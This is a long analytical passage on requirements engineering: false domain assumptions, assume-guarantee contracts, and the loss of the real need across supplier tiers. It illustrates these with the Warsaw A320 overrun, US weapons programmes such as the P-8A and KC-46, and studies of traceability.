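The rules were meant to keep spoilers and reversers from deploying in flight, which could bring an aircraft down. The requirement R was roughly that pilots can use these devices whenever the aircraft is rolling on the runway and never in the air. The software could not directly detect "rolling on the runway", so the engineers used shock absorber load and wheel speed as stand-ins. K was the assumption that these stand-ins correctly indicate whether the aircraft is rolling on the runway.

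The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew the approach about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels touched nine seconds and 755 metres later. During those nine seconds the aircraft rolled at more than 150 knots, the pilot pressed the wheel brakes without effect, and the spoilers and reversers stayed locked. The extra speed prolonged the delay because it kept much of the aircraft's weight on the wings.

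Once the left wheels were down, the devices did what their designers had specified. The spoilers were fully up within two seconds and the reversers reached full power within five. The wheel brakes, which worked only when the wheels were turning fast enough, started after about four seconds. By then too little runway remained to stop the aircraft, which left the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One of the pilots and one passenger died, and 68 people survived. The investigators found that the aircraft had been serviceable before the landing, so the specification (S) held, while the assumptions about the domain (K) were false and the requirement (R) failed.

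The causes of the accident are disputed, which complicates its use as a textbook example. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause. The pilots had accepted a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, landed late and fast, and continued when they could still have climbed away for another attempt. The report adds only that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual "also affected" what the crew did. A later analysis by the same research group at the University of Bielefeld found that the body of the report mentions some fundamental causal factors missing from its list of causes. Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from a wrong assumption about the wheels.

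By a rough calculation from the recorded figures, the aircraft slowed during its rollout by an average of about 2.1 metres per second every second. At that rate it would have needed about 1,800 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, when about 2,030 metres of runway remained. It would have covered the spare 200 metres in little more than two seconds while the braking devices deployed. If the braking systems had responded when the first wheel touched down, the aircraft would probably have stopped near the end of the runway or left it slowly. Both the false assumption and the late, fast touchdown seem to have been necessary for the accident.

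The crew's part also fits the formula, since the braking logic relied on pilots putting both sides of the landing gear down promptly. Lufthansa's manual allowed them to add up to 20 knots in windshear if the runway was long enough, while Airbus's manual allowed 15. Airbus also warned against keeping the extra speed until touchdown. Lufthansa's procedure therefore made a prompt touchdown on both sides less likely in windshear, when it mattered most.

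None of the four views offers an easy fix for a case like this. Engineers could have traced every braking rule to a parent requirement and a passing test without finding the problem. Testers would have found it only if they had tried a fast, banked landing on a wet runway. Ordinary use did not reveal it in time either, even though this aircraft alone had made more than 6,700 flights.

### The rescue aircraft in rough water

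In Zave and Jackson's terms, R is the rescue service's need to find people in time at least three times in four, and S is the set of numbers in the subcontracts. K includes the random-search formula and the assumption that the sea on a rescue is as calm as it was on the test day.

In rough water the sweep width falls to 1 kilometre, though the sensor still meets its specification. Coverage is then 1 × 250 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.75, and P = 1 − exp(−0.75), or about 0.53. The aircraft as built does slightly better, at 0.55, because its contractors exceeded their specifications.

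The service can repair the argument by changing S to require 2 kilometres in rough water, weakening R to promise three rescues in four only on calm days, or adding another system, such as a second aircraft that joins the search whenever the waves are high. It can't do any of these until somebody has written down the hypothesis about calm water and questioned it.

### When the children are enough for the parent

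K and S have to deliver R at every level, because the prime contractor's specification becomes the thing that the subcontractors' specifications must deliver. Van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, gives three conditions for splitting a parent requirement into children correctly, given what engineers know about the domain:

- Completeness: if all the children hold, the parent must hold.
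- Consistency: all the children can hold at the same time.
- Minimality: without any one of the children, the parent would no longer follow.

On the rescue aircraft, the requirements for sweep width, speed and time on station are complete, because they multiply to the 1,500 square kilometres that the parent requirement specifies. They are minimal, because dropping any of them leaves the product unknown. But they may not be consistent. Suppose the sensor achieves its 2-kilometre sweep width only below 200 km/h, which is slower than the required speed. The sensor contractor can pass its test in a slow aircraft and the airframe maker can pass a timed flight, but no single flight can satisfy both requirements.

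Minimality prevents unnecessary work, but it can also lead engineers to remove something the system needs. A second radio looks redundant if the parent requirement is only that the crew can send a position, but it is necessary if they must still be able to do so after one radio fails. Engineers should therefore check whether the parent requirement covers failures adequately before deleting the spare.

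Van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, gives an example of a missing child requirement that a careful reader could overlook. The parent requirement is that each train moves on to the next section of track. Its two children are that a train on a section whose signal shows "go" will reach the next section, and that every signal will eventually show "go". A program searched for a sequence of events that satisfied both children but violated the parent, and found one in which the train went back to the previous section before its signal changed. The missing child was that the train must wait where it is until it moves forward. The program examines only sequences up to a chosen length, so it can find such gaps but can't prove that none remain.

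Assumptions need a similar search. In obstacle analysis, engineers take a statement the argument depends on and ask what could make it false. For an ambulance that must reach the scene in time, the obstacles include a traffic jam, a breakdown, and a failed GPS in an unfamiliar area. The engineers then judge how likely and how serious each obstacle is and add requirements to deal with the worst. If the rescue aircraft's engineers had asked what could make the assumed 2-kilometre sweep width wrong at sea, they might well have thought of waves.

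Obstacle analysis doesn't guarantee that the engineers would have found the problem. Van Lamsweerde defines the completeness of a set of obstacles relative to what engineers know about the domain, so engineers who have never searched a rough sea could finish the analysis and still miss it. Requirements such as "at least three times in four" are also difficult, because the conditions above concern statements that either hold or don't. In *From Worlds to Machines* he concedes that such percentages make derivations much more complicated and that engineers have little support for handling them.

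### Contracts between the parts

Several firms have to satisfy the child requirements separately, usually without seeing each other's designs. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) proposes that each firm work to an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G) in which A is what the firm may assume about everything outside its part and G is what the part must do under that assumption. If A does not hold, the firm is not bound by G. The paper presents such contracts as a technical counterpart to the legal ones between a manufacturer and its suppliers.

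Here are possible contracts for the rescue aircraft:

| Part | The firm may assume | The part must then deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Search speed of at most 260 km/h, and waves of at most half a metre | Sweep width of at least 2 km, at a weight of at most 100 kg |
| Airframe | Sensor and fuel system together weigh at most 400 kg | Search speed between 250 and 260 km/h |
| Fuel system | Search speed of at most 260 km/h | At least 3 h on station, at a weight of at most 300 kg |

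The airframe maker's upper speed limit is new. The original requirement was only for at least 250 km/h, so an airframe that searched at 300 km/h would have met it while breaking the sensor firm's assumption. Engineers find such mismatches by checking each assumption against another firm's guarantee. Sometimes no match is possible. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) defines a set of parts as incompatible if, in every environment, at least one part's assumption is broken.

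The mathematics treats A and G as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete history of what the system and its surroundings do. A part meets its contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. In the standard form of a contract, G also includes every behaviour that breaks A, since the firm has promised nothing there. To combine two contracts, engineers calculate

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

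A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)

Here ∩ means "in both sets", ∪ means "in either" and "not" means "outside the set". The system meets both parts' guarantees. The surroundings must satisfy both firms' assumptions, except in behaviours that the parts' guarantees rule out. For example, the airframe maker has ruled out 300 km/h, so the rescue service doesn't have to.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), the combined contract is the strongest one that a system must satisfy if each of its parts meets its own. If the combined contract refines the buyer's, the assembled system will meet the buyer's contract even if the firms never spoke to each other. Nothing would be lost between tiers, to the extent that the contracts describe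 the world correctly.

The check fails for the rescue aircraft. Other firms' guarantees cover the speed and weight assumptions, but no firm guarantees the wave height. The combined contract therefore guarantees a sweep of 1,500 square kilometres in three hours only in waves of up to half a metre. The rescue service wants the same result in any sea its crews fly over, so the combined contract assumes too much and does not refine the service's contract. The prime contractor learns this by calculation before anyone has built a sensor.

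That depends on the sensor firm having recorded its assumptions about the waves. Benveniste and colleagues argue that incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, which may omit failure rates or interference through shared resources, are a recurrent cause of failure and rework between suppliers. They report that industrial partners in Speeds, a European research project, found that contracts substantially improved the quality of their requirements. This is the participants' opinion, with no comparison to projects that didn't use contracts. But the reason they give is plausible, since people are more likely to ask about missing assumptions when they see an empty "assumes" column than when they read an ordinary specification.

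Contracts also preserve the agreed guarantee even when it no longer matches the need. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes refinement as capturing when one component can safely replace another. The radar that the calm-day threshold excluded would find more people than the camera over a year, but it can't refine the camera's contract because it falls 50 metres short on a calm day. To use the radar, the prime contractor would have to return to the need and write new contracts.

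### Five ways to lose the need

Engineers can lose the need in at least five ways, and defense programs have supplied real cases of all of them.

| Failure | Example on the rescue aircraft |
|---|---|
| False assumption | The sensor firm assumes calm water, and waves halve the sweep width |
| Missing child | The camera detects a swimmer, but no requirement makes it alert the crew |
| Untested interaction between parts | Camera and radio pass their tests separately, but the picture vanishes whenever the crew transmits |
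| Average that hides the important case | Sweep width averages 2 km because it is 3 km in calm water and 1 km in rough |
| Target chosen because it is easy to test | The sensor firm counts bright buoys, which stay where it put them, instead of swimmers |

Interactions are hard to test mainly because there are so many. A system with 200 parts has 19,900 pairs of parts, and some failures involve three parts at once. Interactions can also link subjects that seem unrelated, so an engineer working on one may have no reason to read about the other. Van Lamsweerde describes an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this means the driver is pressing the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioner starts, the engine speeds up, and the brake releases.

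An aircraft can achieve the average sweep width in the table and still miss the need. Suppose that half of all searches take place in rough water. With a constant sweep width of 2 kilometres, the aircraft would find 78 percent of people. With 3 kilometres on calm days and 1 on rough days, the average width is the same, but the aircraft would find 89 percent of people on calm days and 53 percent on rough days. That is 71 percent overall, below the 75 percent needed. The overall rate falls because each extra metre of width finds fewer people than the last. Even if better calm-day performance raised the overall figure above 75 percent, a person in rough water would still have about an even chance of being found.

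Engineers often have a reasonable need for an easier target. A train controller can't observe directly whether the train is moving, so engineers replace "doors stay closed while the train is moving" with "doors stay closed while the measured speed is not zero". Van Lamsweerde lists this substitution as a standard pattern and pairs it with a second child requirement, that the measured speed is zero only when the train is still. Similarly, buoys are a fair substitute for swimmers only if somebody writes down and checks that a sensor that finds buoys at a given distance also finds people there. The designers of the Warsaw aircraft made the same kind of substitution when they used weight on both sets of wheels as the test for contact with the ground.

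### Loss over several tiers

The need usually passes through several levels of contract, and at each one the new target may represent the old one slightly less well. A simple model shows how quickly this can add up. Measure how well a design does on each tier's target in standard deviations from the average design. Let X₀ be its score on the need and X₁ its score on the prime contractor's target, and continue down to X₄ for a component maker four tiers below. Suppose that each score is 0.9 times the one above plus an error that has nothing to do with any earlier score:

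Xₖ₊₁ = 0.9 Xₖ + error

Neighbouring scores then have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in exact proportion. Because the errors contribute nothing on average, the correlation between tiers two steps apart is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and after four steps it is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The component maker's score therefore accounts for only 43 percent of the variation in how well designs serve the need, though every firm could fairly claim that its target closely followed its customer's.

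The real loss may be much smaller or much larger, because errors in different tiers are seldom unrelated. If the prime contractor forgets the waves and everyone below copies its target faithfully, the only loss is that one factor of 0.9. If the component maker knows what the sensor is for, it may even correct the mistake. But errors can also add up in the same direction at each step. Four neighbouring correlations of 0.9 allow any overall correlation between about −0.23 and 1, so somebody has to compare the bottom of the chain with the top, because checking each link separately doesn't establish even that a better component makes a better rescue aircraft.

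The model is also a single line, while real requirements form a tree. A bad sweep width may matter little if the aircraft has speed to spare, but a great deal if the other numbers have no slack. The correlations describe designs that engineers have already seen, so they may not hold if a firm searching hard for a high score finds a design unlike any of them.

### Passing a threshold and chasing a maximum

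A threshold needs a different calculation. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes behavioural goals, which a system either satisfies or doesn't, from soft goals, which engineers use to compare alternatives. Thresholds are behavioural goals. If meeting a child's threshold, together with true assumptions, logically guarantees the parent, then the guarantee holds across any number of tiers, since a chain of valid arguments is valid. But each added tier brings another argument that could be wrong. If each of four arguments has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are is again 66 percent, though in the correlation model that figure measured how faithfully one score follows another.

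A component can meet its specification and still miss the need when buyers set thresholds on targets that only correlate with the need. Suppose the need calls for a design one standard deviation better than average, and each tier sets that same threshold for the tier below. In the four-step model with normally distributed errors, a component that barely passes has about a one-in-three chance of meeting the need. To be 90 percent sure of meeting it, the component maker would have to reach about three standard deviations on its own target, which may be impossible or prohibitively expensive.

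By that model, a team should keep improving its score on its target, as it would under a value function. The best of 100 random designs would score about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the component maker's target and have about an 80 percent chance of meeting the need. But the calculation assumes that the old correlation holds far from the average, where it is least reliable. A sensor team paid for every extra metre could make the camera respond to fainter signals. The camera would find more buoys on calm test days, but in rough water it would also respond to whitecaps, and the crew would spend much of their three hours turning back to look at them.

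## Weapons that met their specifications and failed in use

Pentagon testers have found the same mistakes in real weapons as in the invented rescue aircraft example. In DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2014), J. Michael Gilmore, then director of the operational test office, described two recurring flaws in weapon requirements. Some requirements state technical properties but leave out the mission, and others cover only a narrow set of the conditions in which the services will certainly use the equipment. Program reviews during development mostly track compliance with key performance parameters (KPPs), so senior officials can see years of good results before an operational test contradicts them.

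### A submarine hunter that did not have to find submarines

The Navy uses the P-8A Poseidon mainly to find and sink submarines. Boeing adapted it from the 737-800 airliner to replace the older P-3C Orion patrol aircraft. The crew locates submarines by dropping sonobuoys, which are floating microphones that transmit what they pick up, and attacks them with torpedoes.

The KPPs required the aircraft to be reliable, to have radios and self-protection equipment, and to carry a stated load of sonobuoys and torpedoes over a stated distance, but none required it to find a submarine. In terms of the random-search formula, they covered how far the aircraft could fly but not its sweep width, and an aircraft with a sweep width of zero finds nothing however far it flies. Gilmore raised this example with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose council approved such requirements. He wrote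 that, in an extreme case, a contractor could meet every KPP with an aircraft that "has no mission capability whatsoever".

The real P-8A was much better than that. DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon* gives the results of the Navy's tests from September 2012 to March 2013. The aircraft made 93 flights totalling 561 hours, some of them during exercises in Guam, Britain and Japan.

| What testers examined | Result |
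|---|---|
| Range without refuelling | More than 4,000 nautical miles |
| Share of flights leaving on time | 93.6 percent |
| Availability | Above the 60 percent required |
| Searching a small area after a tip-off | Effective, and similar to the P-3C |
| Searching a broad area by sound | No equivalent to the system on the P-3C |
| Intelligence and reconnaissance | Not effective |

The aircraft did best on the measures closest to its KPPs. DOT&E concluded that the aircraft's ability to search for submarines was only a small fraction of what most Navy operational plans needed. It attributed this shortfall to the missing broad-area system and the limits of current sensor technology against the more difficult submarines.

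The DoD Inspector General (2013) had already urged the Pentagon to postpone full-rate production until the aircraft could perform its primary missions. It warned that buying the first 13 full-rate aircraft on incomplete test results, for about $2.6 billion, could lead to costly retrofits.

Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, defended the P-8A program before the House Armed Services Committee on 28 January 2014. *Kendall Pushes Back on Criticism of Navy's P-8A Poseidon* (Magnuson, 2014) reports that he called the test office's findings "factually correct" but said they ignored "the fact that this was the plan". The Navy had always meant to field an aircraft for local submarine searches and add other capabilities in increments. He said the capabilities it had already installed were working as expected.

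Kendall was right about the plan. The Navy intended to add a broad-area system in the next increment and better sensors around 2019, which is close to what supporters of early delivery recommend. A staged plan explains why some abilities come later, but not why no KPP would have shown whether the first version could do the local searching that Kendall said it was for. A KPP for finding submarines would not have improved the sensors, but the Navy would have had to argue about them before it bought the aircraft, and it might have had to accept a lower figure than its plans assumed.

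In the following year's edition of DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon*, testers rated the aircraft only partially compliant with the KPP for exchanging data with other forces, though the Navy had fixed several of the worst communication problems. In 2016 DOT&E reported that new software had corrected seven earlier deficiencies, with "marginal improvements" to performance. The program is good evidence that a set of KPPs can omit the mission, but it isn't an example of an aircraft that met all its KPPs and proved useless.

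### Faces, splash points and failure counts

The Army planned to give infantry brigades a collection of sensors to warn them of enemy activity. According to DOT&E, the KPPs for some of these sensors required only images in which a viewer could recognise a human face at a stated distance. They did not specify the range at which a sensor had to detect a person, or the probability that it would.

DOT&E persuaded the Army to test the sensors under combat conditions against a capable opponent. The opposing soldiers easily spotted the large antennas that sent the pictures back to the operations centres. Many of the sensors met their KPPs and were still no use to soldiers, so the Army cancelled the parts of the program it did not need. A photograph of a face is easy to score on a test range, but the requirement did not cover whether the sensors would detect an enemy or stay hidden from one.

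The Navy's anti-submarine rocket carries a torpedo away from the ship and drops it into the sea. The Navy judged the rocket on its splash point, which is where the torpedo enters the water. That is a reasonable measure for the rocket's engineers, who did not design the torpedo, but a ship's captain also needs the torpedo to hit the submarine. DOT&E judged the rocket's torpedo, the Mk 54, not operationally effective as an offensive weapon. It performed below its own thresholds against targets that used realistic evasion tactics. The P-8A aircraft carries the same torpedo, so one weak component reduced the value of two systems whose own requirements did not depend on it.

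The Navy's remote minehunter, an unmanned, diesel-powered vehicle that travelled mostly submerged and towed a sonar, met or missed its reliability requirement depending on the definition of "failure". The Navy required it to run for an average of 75 hours between failures serious enough to stop its mission. It averaged 192.5 hours under the program's own rules for counting failures and 31.3 hours under operational rules.

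If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of completing a mission without one is exp(−t/m), where t is the mission length and m is the average time between failures. For a 24-hour mission, that chance is about 73 percent at the required 75 hours between failures, 88 percent at the program's figure, and 46 percent at the operational figure. A commander relying on the program's figure would expect a failure in roughly one mission in eight, but the operational figure implies failures in more than half.

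The vehicle had twice failed to complete its planned operational test because of poor reliability, and in 2010 the Pentagon ordered a program to make it more reliable. Navy officials told Congress in 2013 that testing had shown reliability "substantially exceeding requirements", but DOT&E's statistical analysis found no evidence of improvement across three successive versions. The Pentagon's own acquisition office still published an estimate of 75.3 hours, just above the requirement, in its annual reports of March 2015 and March 2016. The Navy cancelled the system in early 2016, after two senators had written to express concern. It also put off operational testing of its ship-based mine-clearing equipment until at least fiscal year 2020.

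This account comes from DOT&E, which was a party to the argument, and Gilmore was openly irritated. But the Navy's decision to cancel supports it. The Army's programme for a new light truck suggests an easy precaution. After comparing three competing manufacturers, only one of which met the reliability goals, DOT&E advised buyers to agree early on what counts as a failure.

A requirement can specify the right measure but the wrong test conditions. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon rushed to buy heavily armoured trucks, known as MRAPs, to protect crews from roadside bombs. The program office planned to test them only against the explosive size in the KPP, which was smaller than bombs already known in the places where the trucks were going. DOT&E insisted on larger charges, which exposed serious weaknesses and large differences in protection between the versions. The program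 office then developed changes that it could fit to trucks already in use. Because the KPP assumed an outdated threat, crews could have died in trucks that met it.

### The boom and the cameras on the KC-46

The KC-46 is a Boeing 767 airliner converted into a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight. An operator extends a boom, a rigid telescoping tube, into a receptacle on the aircraft flying behind. Operators on older tankers watch through a window, but the KC-46 operator sits near the cockpit and uses cameras and a display, called the remote vision system.

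Boeing's 2011 contract to develop the KC-46 tanker capped the government's payment for development at $4.9 billion and required Boeing to correct deficiencies at its own expense. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019) reported that program officials still expected the tanker to meet all 21 of its high-level performance goals, including nine key performance parameters. By then, testers had found three critical deficiencies, two in the vision system and one in the boom, that could damage the aircraft the tanker refuelled.

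The cameras and the boom failed in different ways. The contract sensibly required the vision system to give sufficient visual clarity in all lighting conditions, but the system did not meet that requirement. At certain sun angles the picture washed out or went black. The display also gave too little sense of depth, so the boom sometimes touched the receiving aircraft outside its receptacle without the operator knowing. On a stealth aircraft such as the F-22, this can scrape off the radar-absorbing coating.

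The contract did not specify how much force it should take to compress the refueling boom. In August 2016 the Air Force accepted Boeing's proposed figure without fully testing the boom, and Boeing built to that figure. The boom was too stiff for light aircraft. Pilots of the A-10 and F-16 had to add thrust to hold their position against it, and when the boom disconnected, the extra thrust could throw the aircraft forward into it. On the A-10, whose receptacle is in the nose, the boom could hit the windshield.

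The KC-46's boom met its specification but failed its users, and the Air Force had to pay for the redesign. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022) puts the estimated cost at $140 million for the redesign and $219.2 million to fit the new boom to existing aircraft. The Pentagon's inspector general also blamed the program's managers. Boeing had presented a boom that differed significantly from the one it first proposed, and the managers had not made sure its critical technologies were demonstrated in a relevant environment.

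In 2019 Boeing agreed to redesign and replace the cameras at no cost to the government, and the Air Force was withholding 20 percent of the price of each aircraft until it did. The two then disagreed about whether Boeing was fully responsible for developing a new system. In April 2020 they agreed that Boeing would develop one, but that the Air Force would pay for any design changes after the preliminary design review, an early check of whether a design can meet the need. GAO concluded that this effectively reversed the original terms. Also in April 2020, the Air Force released $882 million of the withheld money to help Boeing with supply problems during the pandemic.

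The contract still protected the government from most of the overrun. Inside Defense reported that by January 2022 Boeing had spent $5.5 billion of its own money on remedial work. But the cameras weaken the argument that a fixed-price performance specification leaves the contractor with the risk. The Air Force needed tankers, its old ones were about 60 years old on average, and Boeing was the only firm building new ones. A buyer in that position can have a clear requirement, a clear breach and a contract in its favor, and still pay part of the cost.

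An earlier trial could have helped with both parts. In March 2014, GAO found that the program was well past its main design reviews but had not tested the original vision system in a realistic environment. The problems appeared three years later, in flight tests.

The latest of these accounts, DOT&E's *KC-46A Pegasus*, reports that neither fix was finished in fiscal year 2024. Testers had collected 85 percent of the planned flight data since the operational test began in May 2019, and they could not collect the rest without the new boom and cameras. The Air Force expected to begin flight tests of both during fiscal year 2025. The tanker could refuel 26 of 27 types of aircraft, with restrictions, and the A-10 was still waiting for the new boom. Meanwhile, the Air Force kept buying tankers. Under its 2022 plans, it would have ordered at least 118 of the 175 production aircraft before testing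 of the repairs was finished.

### Sorting the failures

All five of the ways to lose a need on the rescue aircraft appear in these programs.

| System | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured trucks | The KPP assumed smaller bombs than crews would face | False assumption |
| P-8A | No KPP covered finding a submarine | Missing child |
| KC-46 boom | The boom met its own figure but pushed light aircraft out of position | Untested interaction |
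| KC-46 readiness rate | The rate included tankers that could not refuel | Average that hides the important case |
| Infantry sensors | Recognisable faces stood in for detected enemies | Target chosen because it is easy to test |
| Anti-submarine rocket | The splash point stood in for a hit | Target chosen because it is easy to test |
| Minehunter | A lenient count of failures stood in for reliability at sea | Target chosen because it is easy to test |

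The Air Force wants at least 90 percent of its KC-46s to be mission capable, and the actual rate was well below that. The rate also counted partially capable aircraft, including tankers with a broken boom. When DOT&E left out aircraft that could not do their main job, the rate fell by a further 24 percent on average.

Some of the labels are debatable. The boom could also be labeled "missing child", since the contract had no figure for stiffness, and an operational tester would say that the minehunter simply failed its requirement. The tanker's cameras don't belong in the table, because the Air Force asked for the right thing and did not get it.

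Targets that were easy to measure account for three of the seven rows, and testers sometimes ask for such targets. The Navy first drafted a KPP for a new destroyer radar as a probability of successful defence against missiles. Verifying it would have taken hundreds of dummy ballistic and anti-ship missiles, so DOT&E suggested measuring times and ranges instead, and the Navy adopted something similar. DOT&E says that this reduced the testing and kept the desired capability. That may well be true, but it depends on the link between the radar's detection range and the ship's survival, which someone has to check separately. The rocket's splash point was a poor measure because the torpedo did not work.

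### Missing the requirement and meeting the need

A requirement can also be stricter than the need. In its initial operational test, the Virginia-class submarine missed the thresholds for two of its KPPs. It performed as well as or better than the older Los Angeles class in every mission area, so DOT&E judged it effective and suitable. Some of its torpedo shots failed the accuracy requirement, but such shots often hit the target, presumably because a torpedo that can steer itself doesn't need to be aimed perfectly.

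DOT&E describes KPPs as necessary but not sufficient, although the Virginia submarine suggests that meeting them is not always necessary. A buyer who canceled the program over a missed threshold could have lost a submarine better than the ones it already had.

The Army's Gray Eagle drone missed its reliability thresholds but met its goal for availability, the share of time that equipment is ready to use. Availability depends on repairs as well as failures:

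availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Suppose the Army wants a drone that runs 100 hours between failures and is available 80 percent of the time. A drone that meets the first requirement but takes 30 hours to repair is available only 77 percent of the time. One that fails every 50 hours but takes 5 hours to repair is available 91 percent of the time. A commander who needs drones in the air would prefer the second drone, even though it misses the reliability requirement.

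The second drone still needs twice as many repairs for the same flying hours, so it needs more spare parts and perhaps more mechanics, and a failure in flight can mean losing the drone. The Army would have to know which of these problems the reliability threshold was meant to limit before it could decide whether missing it mattered. Engineers are supposed to record that kind of information in the requirement's rationale.

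Testers can also catch an excessive requirement before a system fails to meet it. The Army's new light truck originally had to average 4,500 miles between serious failures, far more than comparable vehicles achieve. After DOT&E and others objected, the Army's user representatives reduced the figure to 2,400 and based their rationale on the truck's mission. By the formula used for the minehunter, this change lowers the chance of completing a 100-mile trip without a serious failure from about 98 percent to about 96 percent. A manufacturer could meet the lower requirement, and a test could check it.

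### How often it happens

Gilmore chose most of these examples for his final annual report to Congress, where he was defending the value of independent testing, so he picked programs in which his office had found something the requirements missed. GAO's material has a similar bias, since members of Congress asked it to monitor the KC-46 because Boeing was having problems. The facts of the main cases are fairly secure, as Kendall accepted those about the P-8A and the Air Force is paying for the boom, but we can't tell from these cases how common such failures are.

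According to the same annual report, 26 systems went through an operational test in fiscal year 2016 after the Pentagon had approved initial production.

| Reliability result in fiscal year 2016 | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the requirements | 11 | 42 percent |
| Met them for some parts of the system | 4 | 15 percent |
| Failed to meet them | 4 | 15 percent |
| Not assessable (too little data or no requirement) | 7 | 27 percent |

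Of the 19 systems that testers could assess, 11 (58 percent) met their requirements in full. That is a poor result for equipment already in production, though the sample is small and covers a single year.

The seven that nobody could assess are nearly as worrying, and short tests explain some of the difficulty. Over three years, DOT&E found that 13 percent of reliability requirements had a planned test shorter than the requirement itself. If the requirement is 75 hours between failures, a system has to run for about 121 hours without failing before testers can be 80 percent confident that it meets the requirement. A 60-hour test could reveal a very unreliable system but couldn't confirm that a system met the requirement.

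Even a perfect count of systems that missed their reliability requirements would not show how many met their requirements without doing the job, as the P-8A and the infantry sensors could. It would also include failures like the Gray Eagle's, although those drones were available when the Army wanted them. The money lost on cancelled programs does not measure the problem either. A 2016 Pentagon report put that loss at $58 billion over two decades and counted 22 major programs among those cancelled, but programs are also cancelled because they cost too much or because the need has changed, as happened with the Army's M10 Booker.

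The useful figures would be the share of systems that met every KPP but that testers found ineffective or unsuitable, and the share that missed a KPP but that testers found acceptable. If both were small, buyers could trust their KPPs and save money on trials. If the first were large, Gilmore's case for mission testing would be very strong. Someone could calculate both from the test office's annual reports, which evaluate each weapon's effectiveness and suitability and often record how it did against its KPPs. That has become harder since the unclassified reports disappeared from the office's website.

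## Whether traceability improves results or only adds paperwork

Most of the evidence on what traceability is worth comes from software, because experiments are easier to run there. Researchers can give dozens of people small program changes to make, with trace links for some tasks and without them for others. They can't repeat the development of the KC-46 with better links to see whether the boom turns out differently.

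### Programmers with and without links

Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, ran a controlled experiment in which 71 people repeated real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. Only half of the tasks came with trace links. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend more on problem solving than on programming skill.

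With traceability links, participants worked 24 percent faster on average and produced 50 percent more correct solutions. If "24 percent faster" means they took 24 percent less time, they produced nearly twice as many correct solutions per hour.

This experiment is the strongest evidence for traceability, because the researchers controlled which tasks had links. But the participants received links that somebody else had made, so the experiment doesn't measure the effort of making them. It also tested whether people could solve a given maintenance task, not whether the software's users needed the change.

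### Projects that keep more links

In *Preventing Defects*, Rempel and Mäder (2017) measured how completely traceability links supported four development activities in 24 medium to large open-source projects, then compared this with the number of defects. For three of the four activities, more complete links were associated with fewer defects.

These were real defects in working software, which a paper exercise can't provide. But developers who record links probably also review their code more carefully, and that care could prevent the defects by itself. A project with sloppy records would probably fail to record some defects as well as some links, which would bias the result the other way by making its poorly traced code look better than it was.

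*The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study* (Elm and Goldenson, 2012) reports another correlation, from a survey of 148 projects by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. People on the projects reported which systems engineering practices they had used and how the project had done against its budget, schedule and technical requirements. The correlation between requirements work and performance, measured as gamma, was 0.44. Among pairs of projects that differed on both measures, the project with more requirements work performed better in 72 percent of pairs and worse in 28 percent, and gamma is the difference between those shares.

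That is a fairly strong association, but requirements work also includes interviewing users, writing requirements and agreeing on changes, so the survey can't show how much of it is due to tracing. The same people rated the work and the result, and people on a successful project may rate its paperwork more favorably. Meeting the technical requirements also counted as success, so the P-8A aircraft would have scored well on most of its key performance parameters whether or not it could find submarines.

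The largest dataset comes from Jama Software, which sells software for managing requirements. Its press release *Requirements Traceability Measured & Benchmarked for the First Time* (2022) covers more than 40,000 projects, which the company ranked by a "Traceability Score" of its own design. Projects in the top quarter ran tests and detected defects 2.5 times as fast as those in the bottom quarter. They also did nearly twice as well on the number of tests completed and the share passed.

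With forty thousand projects, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident, but the sample size doesn't explain it. A project with enough money and time will probably fill in its links and also finish its tests. Comparing projects within the same company would rule out some explanations like this, and Jama could do so, since 57 percent of the companies had projects in more than one quarter of the ranking. Until someone outside Jama makes that comparison, the benchmark is weak evidence that links cause any improvement.

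### Records that nobody uses

Even engineers who must keep trace links often don't keep them properly. *Mind the Gap* (Rempel, Mäder and two colleagues, 2014) compared the links in seven safety-critical software systems, from industries such as aviation, medical devices and railways, with the guidelines that applied to them. It found missing paths and redundant or inconsistent data, and none of the systems fully conformed.

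A supporter of tracing would conclude that the engineers should have tried harder, while a sceptic would suspect that they kept the links they found useful and neglected those only an inspector would read. The study can't show which is right, because it measured how well the records conformed to the guidelines, not how safe the systems were.

Even a completed record can be useless when it was required. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod over the preceding years. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that most people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and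 that the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise. He judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

A safety case contains more argument than a trace matrix does, but both are supposed to help by exposing gaps, which works only if someone who wants to know about the gaps looks at them. In the Nimrod safety case, BAE Systems had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave its customer the impression that the work was complete, and the customer accepted it.

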